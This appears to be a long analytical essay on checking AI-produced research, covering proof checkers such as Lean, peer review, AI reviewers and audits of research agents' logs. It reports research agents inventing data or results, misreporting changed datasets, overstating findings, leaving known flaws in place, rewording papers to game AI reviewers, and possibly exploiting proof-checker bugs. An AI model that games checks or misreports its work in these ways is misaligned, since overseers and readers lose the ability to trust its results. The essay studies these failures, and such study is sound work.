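Repeated attempts can make up for a very low success rate, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n given earlier shows. If each independent attempt has a chance p = 0.001 of being right, at least one of n = 5,000 attempts is right about 99 per cent of the time. If a checker passes every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the agent can discard the failures and keep a correct proof, so even a model that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can reliably produce correct proofs.

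Now let the checker wrongly pass 1 per cent of bad answers. Among the 5,000 attempts, about 5 right answers pass and so do about 50 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only about 9 per cent of the time. More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the general formula is:

P(right, given that it passes) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

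The table gives this probability for three levels of difficulty.

| Chance that one attempt is right | No wrong answers pass | 0.01% of wrong answers pass | 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 99.96% | 96% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 91% | 9% |

A checker that passes 1 per cent of wrong answers looks dependable on a familiar problem that the model gets right one time in five. On an unfamiliar problem that the model gets right once in 1,000 tries, most of the answers that pass are wrong. Unfamiliarity therefore reduces reliability more when checking is poor. The same model can be reliable on a proof and unreliable on an open-ended question, where the only check may be a reviewer's opinion.

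Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make independent mistakes. If each passes 1 per cent of wrong answers, both would pass only 0.01 per cent, which would raise the share of approved answers that are correct from 9 per cent to 91. But two language models trained on much the same text may well share their mistakes. An agent that keeps revising until a reviewer approves may also find the kinds of error the reviewer misses. There is a similar risk when agents optimise a score in alignment research.

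Exact checking of research-level proofs was rare until recently because people had to spell out every step down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language most popular with mathematicians.

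In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that uses a language model to propose proof strategies and Lean to verify each step. It solved nine open Erdős problems, as The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports.

### Proofs found before the exact check

The calculation can't be the whole explanation, because the exact check came last in some of the largest successes. After the Navier–Stokes agents reached their solution, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Until then, the agents and staff had to decide which unfinished ideas to pursue without a complete formal proof to guide them.

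OpenAI's next release is even harder to explain by many repeated attempts. On 6 October it published 722 papers, organised into 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems that it had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, or fragments of text. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens. A few million tokens is enough for some false starts but hardly enough for thousands of full attempts at a hard theorem.

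Many of these proofs also had no exact check when they appeared. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent had a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in papers that had no Lean code.

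Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is very few, even though few people can have read most of the papers closely. If that rate holds up, the model is much better at judging its own proofs than the research agents were at judging their own experiments. One likely reason is that a proof contains everything needed to check it. A model can reread a step and look for a counterexample without collecting data, while an agent studying a plasma may need results from an experiment it never ran. Developers can also reward correct mathematics automatically during training.

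The model still failed on most of the 4,000 problems. It produced results on about 9 per cent of them, and by OpenAI's count 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, or about 6 per cent of all the problems tried. Another 27 per cent of the results solved special cases. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent. Even the lower rate is extraordinary for major open problems, but it means that a list of solved problems is a poor guide to what will happen on the next one. The rate also doesn't show how the model failed. An agent that reports that it is stuck wastes some computing time, while one that returns a convincing false proof also wastes the reader's time.

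### How unfamiliar the solved problems were

A famous open problem may be closer to the training distribution than it sounds. Mathematicians have usually written about it for decades, proved special cases and published the tools that seem most promising. A theorem that a model recalls correctly is also still true for a new problem, whereas the law of gravity it learned would be false in an invented world with altered gravity.

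The Navier–Stokes proof had a head start of this kind. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the outside force, an often-overlooked part of the equations, might be enough to make them break down. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach with Alpöge about a year before the announcement. Using language models, the pair proved in August 2026 that the Euler equations break down under a force. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour helps because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

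Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning which method the pair were using. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work and says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It concedes that it can't rule out a small possibility that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This would be another form of contamination in a test of how AI handles unfamiliar problems, and outsiders can't measure it.

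It is easier to judge how new the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is, because mathematicians have analysed it in detail. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises it into four main steps and connects each to existing work on functions of bits and on probability in combinatorics. One step has a close relative in a "butterfly lemma" by David Reimer. Researchers had also proved many special cases, some only months earlier. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. This is consistent with the proof being a new combination of mostly familiar parts. However, experts explaining a proof naturally look for links to what they know, and those links don't show how hard the combination was to find.

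AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs to improve a measured score, had more modest results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 math problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short for the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, so the system's advantage was probably that it could work on so many problems at once.

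The result on matrix multiplication fits this pattern less well. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls expecting that proving the exponent is above 2 would be hardly easier than proving P ≠ NP. Over the decades, colleagues had told Aaronson they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Training on their papers should have biased a model toward that view, but the proof contradicts it.

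The Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, also turned out to be false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge disproved it in July 2026 with the model Claude Fable 5, and that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

These cases show that a model's learned prior doesn't have to determine the answer when a proof can show that the prior is wrong. The prior can still affect which answers a model pursues. OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes reduced that risk by assigning separate groups of agents to prove and disprove smoothness, so some agents had to work on each answer regardless of the prior. Researchers could try the same instruction on open-ended questions, but there the two groups might produce equally persuasive papers.

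Nobody can yet say how new the main ideas behind the Riemann hypothesis result are, because Alpöge released 17 million lines of code without a readable proof.

### What a proof checker cannot certify

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. No one could prove this version, but a different mistake might make a hard theorem trivial to prove.

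An obvious mismatch between a paper and its Lean code can also mislead a hurried reader. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

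Checking the statement can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. In its AI-written formal proof, the definitions that the statement depends on fill about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

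The Riemann hypothesis was a much better case because people had written the statement first. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published it more than a year before the proof, and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Within a day of the release, volunteers ran the four checks set out in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

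- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check guards against faults in Lean itself. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to, but wrote a new checker with a formal proof of its correctness (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). This checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

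Open-ended research rarely has anything equivalent to the formal statement in Mathlib. Someone who asks why a training method makes models more truthful can't write down in advance exactly what a correct answer would say. The scientists who set the 15 follow-up projects came closest, with detailed criteria, but a judge still had to interpret those criteria.

A checker also can't stop people from misinterpreting a correct result. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof came out, one professor told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only a type of speed-up that Aaronson and Ambainis never expected to exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers.

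A checker also can't establish whether a result matters or help anyone understand it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made this objection in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), they warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. A committee of mathematicians later asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and OpenAI declined.

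The Riemann proof supports the medallists' concern. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can still come to understand such proofs, however. Blanc and colleagues, who had seen the Aaronson–Ambainis proof in advance, finished their account of it one day after PSI's announcement. They used Anthropic's public models to help and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the main ideas easier to follow.

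## What reviewers can and cannot tell from the finished paper

Most research comes without a formal proof, so readers judge it mainly from the finished paper. Good writing used to be a sign of good research. Making a clear argument in the correct format, with dozens of relevant references, took weeks of work by someone who knew the field, and people who wrote carefully had often run their experiments carefully too. A language model can produce the same kind of text in minutes, whether or not the experiments are any good.

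### Writing quality as a signal

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how far this signal has broken down. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). To find the ones written with AI help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, identified how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

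After authors started using AI, the number of papers they posted rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 per cent on SSRN (mainly social science), relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using it.

The team measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

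A lower score means harder reading. Text that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, while the same text at 2.0 syllables per word would score about 12. The team used peer-reviewed publication as a stand-in for quality, checking which of the preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with AI help. The same was true of promotional language. The team found the same reversal in the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using referees' scores instead of publication.

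The reversal appeared in all three collections and at the conference, so it is probably not a quirk of one dataset. Its cause is less certain, because referees may have marked some papers down for prose that sounded machine-written rather than for weak research. The detector covered only abstracts and would miss AI text that an author had edited heavily. People probably did most of the research in these papers, so the study is good evidence about AI writing but only indirect evidence about papers by research agents.

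A wide range of references is also weaker evidence than it used to be that an author has read widely. After authors started using AI, they became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer and less famous work. Kusumegi and colleagues see this as a benefit, since AI seems to help authors find more of the literature. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only references it could confirm were real, so the study can't show how many were invented.

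### How much an acceptance reveals

Peer review was unreliable long before AI wrote papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the second committee rejected 49.5 per cent of the papers the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6 per cent in 2021. In 2021, the two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, even though each was unanimous.

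These decisions were still much better than chance. The 2021 reversal rate for acceptances, 50.6 per cent, was 35 per cent lower than the rate of about 78 per cent expected from random decisions (0.506 / 0.65). The committees also agreed on about three quarters of all decisions, but most of these agreements were rejections.

Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, and weaker still if nobody knows how many papers the developer submitted. If a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). Kirgis and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't have to mention the rejections. Trehan and Chopra, whose AI-written paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, did report their three failed attempts.

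Reviewers also have little time for details. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper may have no way to tell that an experiment never ran.

### AI systems as reviewers

Conferences short of reviewers have begun to use AI in peer review, and some reviewers use it even where the rules forbid it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector classed 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated.

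On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores predicted the conference's decision better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 per cent of the time. The comparison probably favours people somewhat. Most of the papers are likely to have had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The conference's decision also depends on the reviews, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

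In a controlled test on 60 of the papers, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with the human scores, so agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, with averages of 7.3 out of 10 from GPT and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from people. They reused stock questions too, and Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers contained the words "how does the method handle".

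AI reviewers also respond to wording. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers without new experiments, the AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In a test of 100 papers, 40 of them AI-written, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the abstract could raise the ratings (*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, 2026). A research agent that revises its paper until an AI reviewer approves may therefore improve only the wording.

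The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI 2026, participants preferred AI reviews to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But they also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

Reviewers appear to do worse at detecting outright fabrication. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gave AI reviewers 50 real conference submissions and 50 papers with made-up results. Their accuracy in telling the two apart ranged from 45 to 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The most accurate reviewer caught 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45 per cent of the real ones. If one paper in ten were fabricated, only about 17 per cent of the papers it flagged would be fabricated.

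The reviewers, three OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier, often raised a concern about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. When Jiang and colleagues told them to look for fabrication as part of the review, the share of papers that drew at least one such concern rose from 57 to 86 per cent, and the share with scores high enough for acceptance also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The reviewers saw only the paper and could not run code, so newer systems with better tools may do better.

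### Promising ideas and unsound papers

A research idea is easier to make convincing than a finished study, because it has no results that could go wrong. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scored AI work at both stages. Six models proposed ideas for 201 topics from workshops at leading machine-learning conferences, and two AI judges rated the ideas between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10 on average. For ten of the topics, three of the models produced complete papers, with the coding agent Claude Code running the experiments. The papers averaged 7.4 to 7.8 for clarity, but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness and 3.8 to 4.7 overall.

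In eight of ten tasks, Claude Code's results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments. When a program crashed or software was missing, the agent tended to make up plausible numbers, even when its instructions forbade this. The widely quoted figure of 80 per cent comes from these ten tasks and a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It is a poor guide to current agents, which rarely faked results outright in the follow-up papers that Lee and colleagues graded.

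Ten experienced reviewers also graded the finished papers, two to each paper. They caught some of the invented results from the text alone. One reviewer noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 in an experiment where it should have scored about 0.5. But the reviewers mostly read only the papers, while the AI judges also had the code and found more invented results. The average soundness score was 4.42 from the reviewers and 3.73 from the AI judges.

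The two AI judges often disagreed, so the choice of judge can decide which research agent looks better. Chen and colleagues compared their own system, MLR-Agent, with AI Scientist-v2, a later version of The AI Scientist. Gemini gave AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.2. Claude reversed the order, giving AI Scientist-v2 an average of 3.5 and MLR-Agent 5.7.

The papers covered far fewer topics than the ideas, and the judges scored them on different criteria, so the fall from about 8 for ideas to less than 5 for papers isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Si, Hashimoto and Yang ran a more direct test in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated ideas about language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea at random, from an AI or a person, spent more than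 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI ideas lost their early lead.

An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts found that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without credit. One would expect such borrowing from a model that falls back on familiar designs, and an ordinary reviewer, who isn't looking for sources, could easily miss it.

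### Signs an informed reader can use

Some faults leave signs in the text that can help reviewers decide what to check. None of the signs below proves that a paper is unsound, and nobody seems to have measured how often each one appears in good papers. They are less useful for telling whether an AI wrote the paper, because all of them also occur in weak papers by people.

One sign is a claim that is wider than the conditions tested. A reader can check for this by comparing the abstract with the datasets, ranges and settings in the results section. In one of the invented ecosystems, an agent's equation fitted the tested range well but predicted unlimited growth just beyond it. A claim about all population sizes would have been false, and the paper's graphs would not have shown this. Human authors overclaim too, so a reader may wrongly take an overly wide claim as a sign of AI authorship, but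 noticing it can still help them judge the paper.

An agent may also swap the planned measure for an easier one, as Kimi K3 did when it tested its plasma model against a version of the same model. Some medical researchers do this too. It's called outcome switching, and researchers register clinical trials in advance partly to expose it. Reviewers can look for a mismatch between the question in the introduction and the quantity in the main table. But if the agent rewrote the introduction to match what it did, only someone with the original task can see the change. A baseline far below its published score is another warning sign.

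Reviewers need to check the sample size behind a negative result. Suppose a method has a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and a study compares 20 cases that use the method with 20 that don't. A standard significance test will detect the effect only about 15 per cent of the time. If an agent ran one such test on each of six methods with effects of this size, all six tests would come out negative 38 per cent of the time (0.85⁶). To detect the effect 80 per cent of the time, the study would need about 175 cases in each group. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied presented small negative tests of this kind as real findings. Small samples are common in human research too, but a cautious author will call such a test inconclusive, so it is a warning sign when a small study concludes that there is no effect.

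Caveats can also mislead. Their presence alone means little, because although careful authors include them, the language model that rewrote papers for Baumann and colleagues also added hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" without changing the evidence. A caveat matters only if the paper's main claim reflects it, which doesn't happen when the discussion admits that the data were artificial but the title still makes a general claim. AI reviewers are a poor safeguard against this problem. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that they can mistake a limitation that a paper merely discusses for one that it has resolved.

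Invented references are the easiest sign to check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 per cent of the total, cited works that do not exist. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers. Looking up each reference by hand should produce few false alarms, although a typing error or an obscure source can look like an invention. Automatic tools that check papers for errors in general are less dependable, and Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35 per cent.

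An invented reference shows that nobody checked the text carefully, but the experiments may still be sound. A list of real references doesn't show that the experiments are sound, either. In MLR-Bench, MLR-Agent invented references in half its tasks. AI Scientist-v2 invented fewer, but almost all of its papers contained fake results and described methods that it had not used. As *LLM-REVal* (2025) notes, people fabricate results too, and a reviewer can rarely tell unless the paper contradicts itself or gets a fact wrong.

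A reference can also be real but not support the sentence that cites it. Software that only looks up titles will miss this error. Human authors make it too, when they copy a citation from another paper without reading the source. The only reliable check is to read the source, and it makes sense to start with the few references that the main claim depends on.

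## Checking the agent's files and retesting its claims

Readers often can't tell from the finished paper alone whether an experiment ran, but they can usually find out by checking the agent's code, logs, data and intermediate files. These files are much less useful for deciding whether the paper's claim is true, because an agent can keep accurate records of a badly designed experiment. To judge the claim, someone has to test it again, preferably under conditions the agent didn't use.

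### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four flaws in the work of two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the agent tests its method on datasets where high scores come easily.
- **Data leakage:** the agent trains its method on test data, which should stay unseen until the final measurement.
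- **Metric misuse:** the agent reports whichever measure of success looks best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** the agent tries many versions and reports the one that happened to do best on the test data.

The team invented a task to make sure the models had never seen it. The agents had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". In one experiment, the team secretly corrupted 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither agent trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported a score of 100 per cent. It did not always disclose the change of data in its papers.

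Another experiment tested how AI Scientist-v2 picks which result to pursue. The team gave it five versions of a project and swapped their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 chose that version in 49 per cent of trials, compared with none before the swap.

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Data leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the agents' own work, so the team added them by hand. For leakage, they edited the code to include the test data in training and changed the logs to match. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The table gives percentages, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

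| Flaw | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5 | 72.5 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0 | 73.5 | 29 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5 | 70.0 | 27 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 | 30 |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than guessing. Access to the agent's files helped with every flaw and raised the share of flawed projects the auditor caught from 47 to 78 per cent.

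Even with the logs and code, the auditor still raised many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, it would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 projects without the flaw, so only 22 per cent of its flags would be right. With the paper alone, about 11 per cent would be right, barely more than the 10 per cent expected from flagging projects at random.

The experiment probably overstates how much the files help an auditor detect planted leakage. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no clue. The auditor's instructions also described the flaw to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a small model from 2025, and newer ones should do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any paper an AI system produces.

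### Tracing each number to its source

Part of the comparison between a paper and its files needs little scientific judgement, and *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a checklist for that part. The auditor confirms that every function and file named in the report exists, that every setting matches the code, and that every experimental value matches the raw results. The auditor must also verify each suspected error before changing the report. The integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown* required similar comparisons.

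Software can do some of this, but a simple search for a reported number shows only that the number occurs somewhere in the agent's files, not that it comes from the right experiment. If an agent reports 0.83 as the accuracy on new patients, but 0.83 was the accuracy on the training set, the search will still find it. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, a simple search accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

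Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also examines the words around the number. The checker scores how well those words identify one particular result in the files, and compares that score with the scores for nearby decoy values. Of the 85 hand-labelled claims it certified, 78 (92 per cent) were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23 per cent of the claims it examined, and in two samples people could trace 57 and 72 per cent of the claims it had not certified. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the claim, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence traced more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

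Even perfect tracing misses a mistake that is repeated in all the files. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that checks whether every reported number matches its source. It flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log did not match, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them.

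The two kinds of checker also complemented each other on faulty data. A program based on the datasets' documentation found 92 of 140 faulty items and the AI auditor found 65. Together they found 112, so both caught only 45 of the same items. The auditor flagged 2.9 per cent of the clean items.

Dong's auditor did much worse on scientific code. It flagged 87.7 per cent of the defective programs but also 68.7 per cent of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a program written for one step did not solve the whole research problem. Rewording the task to focus on the single step reduced these figures to 72.8 and 36.0 per cent. The programs were the same both times, so an auditor's error rate depends heavily on the wording of its task.

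Asking the same auditor again has limited benefit. On general programming problems, one reading caught 10.7 per cent of the defective programs and eight readings together caught 30.0 per cent. If every reading had an independent 10.7 per cent chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60 per cent (1 − 0.893⁸), so the auditor evidently misses some defects nearly every time. The extra readings also added false alarms, and the eight together flagged 16.0 per cent of the correct programs.

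Models from three families failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective programs in any of their readings. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification had never settled what the program should do. This is fairly weak evidence, because the raters classified the programs after the experiment and no person did so. The finding still matters for research, because an open-ended question leaves much more unsettled than a programming exercise does, and an auditor can't easily spot a departure from a plan that nobody wrote down.

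### A judge that reads the whole run

The largest study of this type is AutoResearchEval, which Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They made 100 research tasks from published papers in seven fields, including biology, chemistry and geophysics. An agent received the background and the unresolved question, but not the original method or results. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and the other 30 had a score to improve. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

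Experts read complete runs, noted what went wrong, and grouped their notes until no new kinds of failure appeared. They ended up with 45 failure patterns. Each pattern is labeled with one of four causes and with the stage of research where it appears, or as spanning several stages. The table gives each cause's share of all the failures found in the 800 runs.

| Cause | Example | Share of failures |
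|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Overstating a result and hiding negative ones | 33.5% |
| Grounding | Describing a method that the code does not use | 31.0% |
| Depth | Finding a flaw and leaving it in | 27.6% |
| Engineering | Crashes and numerical errors | 7.9% |

The average run had about 16 of the 45 patterns. In 72.1 per cent of runs, the code differed from the method described in the report. In 69.0 per cent, the agent validated its result circularly, for example by testing a model on data it had generated from the same model. In 43.8 per cent, it reached a good result for the wrong reason, such as a hidden bug or a leak of the answer.

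Most commonly, in 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, it compared a simple forecasting model for a building's heating and cooling with a neural network. The abstract opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the data. The agent wrote in its review at the end of the paper that the baseline was almost certainly broken, and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It didn't retrain the network or use a simpler baseline, though it could have done either.

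The 82.5 per cent figure probably overstates how readily agents ignore their own doubts. Fei and colleagues' published prompt tells the agent to finish its report, reread it as a sceptical reviewer, and add a section naming the weakest point, but not to revise the report. An agent that followed these instructions exactly would often name a flaw and leave it uncorrected. Fei and colleagues also treat this group of patterns as less certain than the others, because labelling them requires a judgement about the agent's reasoning. The heating example shows that the failure is real, but a fairer measure of its frequency would need a prompt that asks for a revision.

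### How the judge works and how often it is right

Fei and colleagues had an AI agent review the 800 runs because no team could read them all at this depth. The judge, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, reviews each run with no memory of the others. It receives the task, the complete log, the final code and data, and the report. It can run code but can't search the internet. A log can exceed four million characters, so the judge uses a small search tool instead of reading all of it.

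The judge then writes an analysis with a section for each stage of research. Every criticism must cite evidence, such as a line in the log or an exact value. The judge also follows nine rules meant to prevent mistakes from earlier rounds. For example, it must assess the final version of the agent's code, check each citation against the search log, and give the agent no credit for naming a flaw without fixing it. It must also quickly check sizes and units, and rerun a calculation if the result looks suspicious and rerunning it takes little compute.

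A separate program rejects analyses that are too short, vague or repetitive, and the judge then tries again. Finally, a language model matches each criticism to one of the 45 patterns, or to none.

Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The judge agreed with the experts on 92.1 per cent of decisions about whether a run had a particular pattern. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most runs lack most patterns, and two judges who often answer "no" will often agree. The reported kappa of 0.75 implies that chance alone would give about 68 per cent agreement. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other in their final round.

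For comparison, the same model read only the transcript in a single pass. The table also shows what each method's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real flaws it finds) would mean for a batch of runs with 1,000 real flaws.

| Measure | Single reading of the transcript | Judge with all the files |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
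| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Real flaws found, of 1,000 | 635 | 807 |
| False alarms | about 270 | about 138 |

The judge would flag 807 / 0.854, or about 945 flaws, of which 138 would be false alarms. It would miss 193 real ones.

These results support giving auditors the files, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the files, because the judge also had detailed rules, far more time and the ability to run code. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the auditor the same detection rules with and without the files.

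The judge also normally had to include at least 28 separate criticisms in an analysis, and after a rejection it had to include at least five more than in its last attempt. These quotas could lead it to count minor complaints as failures. The experts' agreement reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because they used the same list of patterns, which they had refined on the same 50 runs. Nobody put human research projects through the same process, so it is unclear how many of the 45 patterns a competent scientist's files would show.

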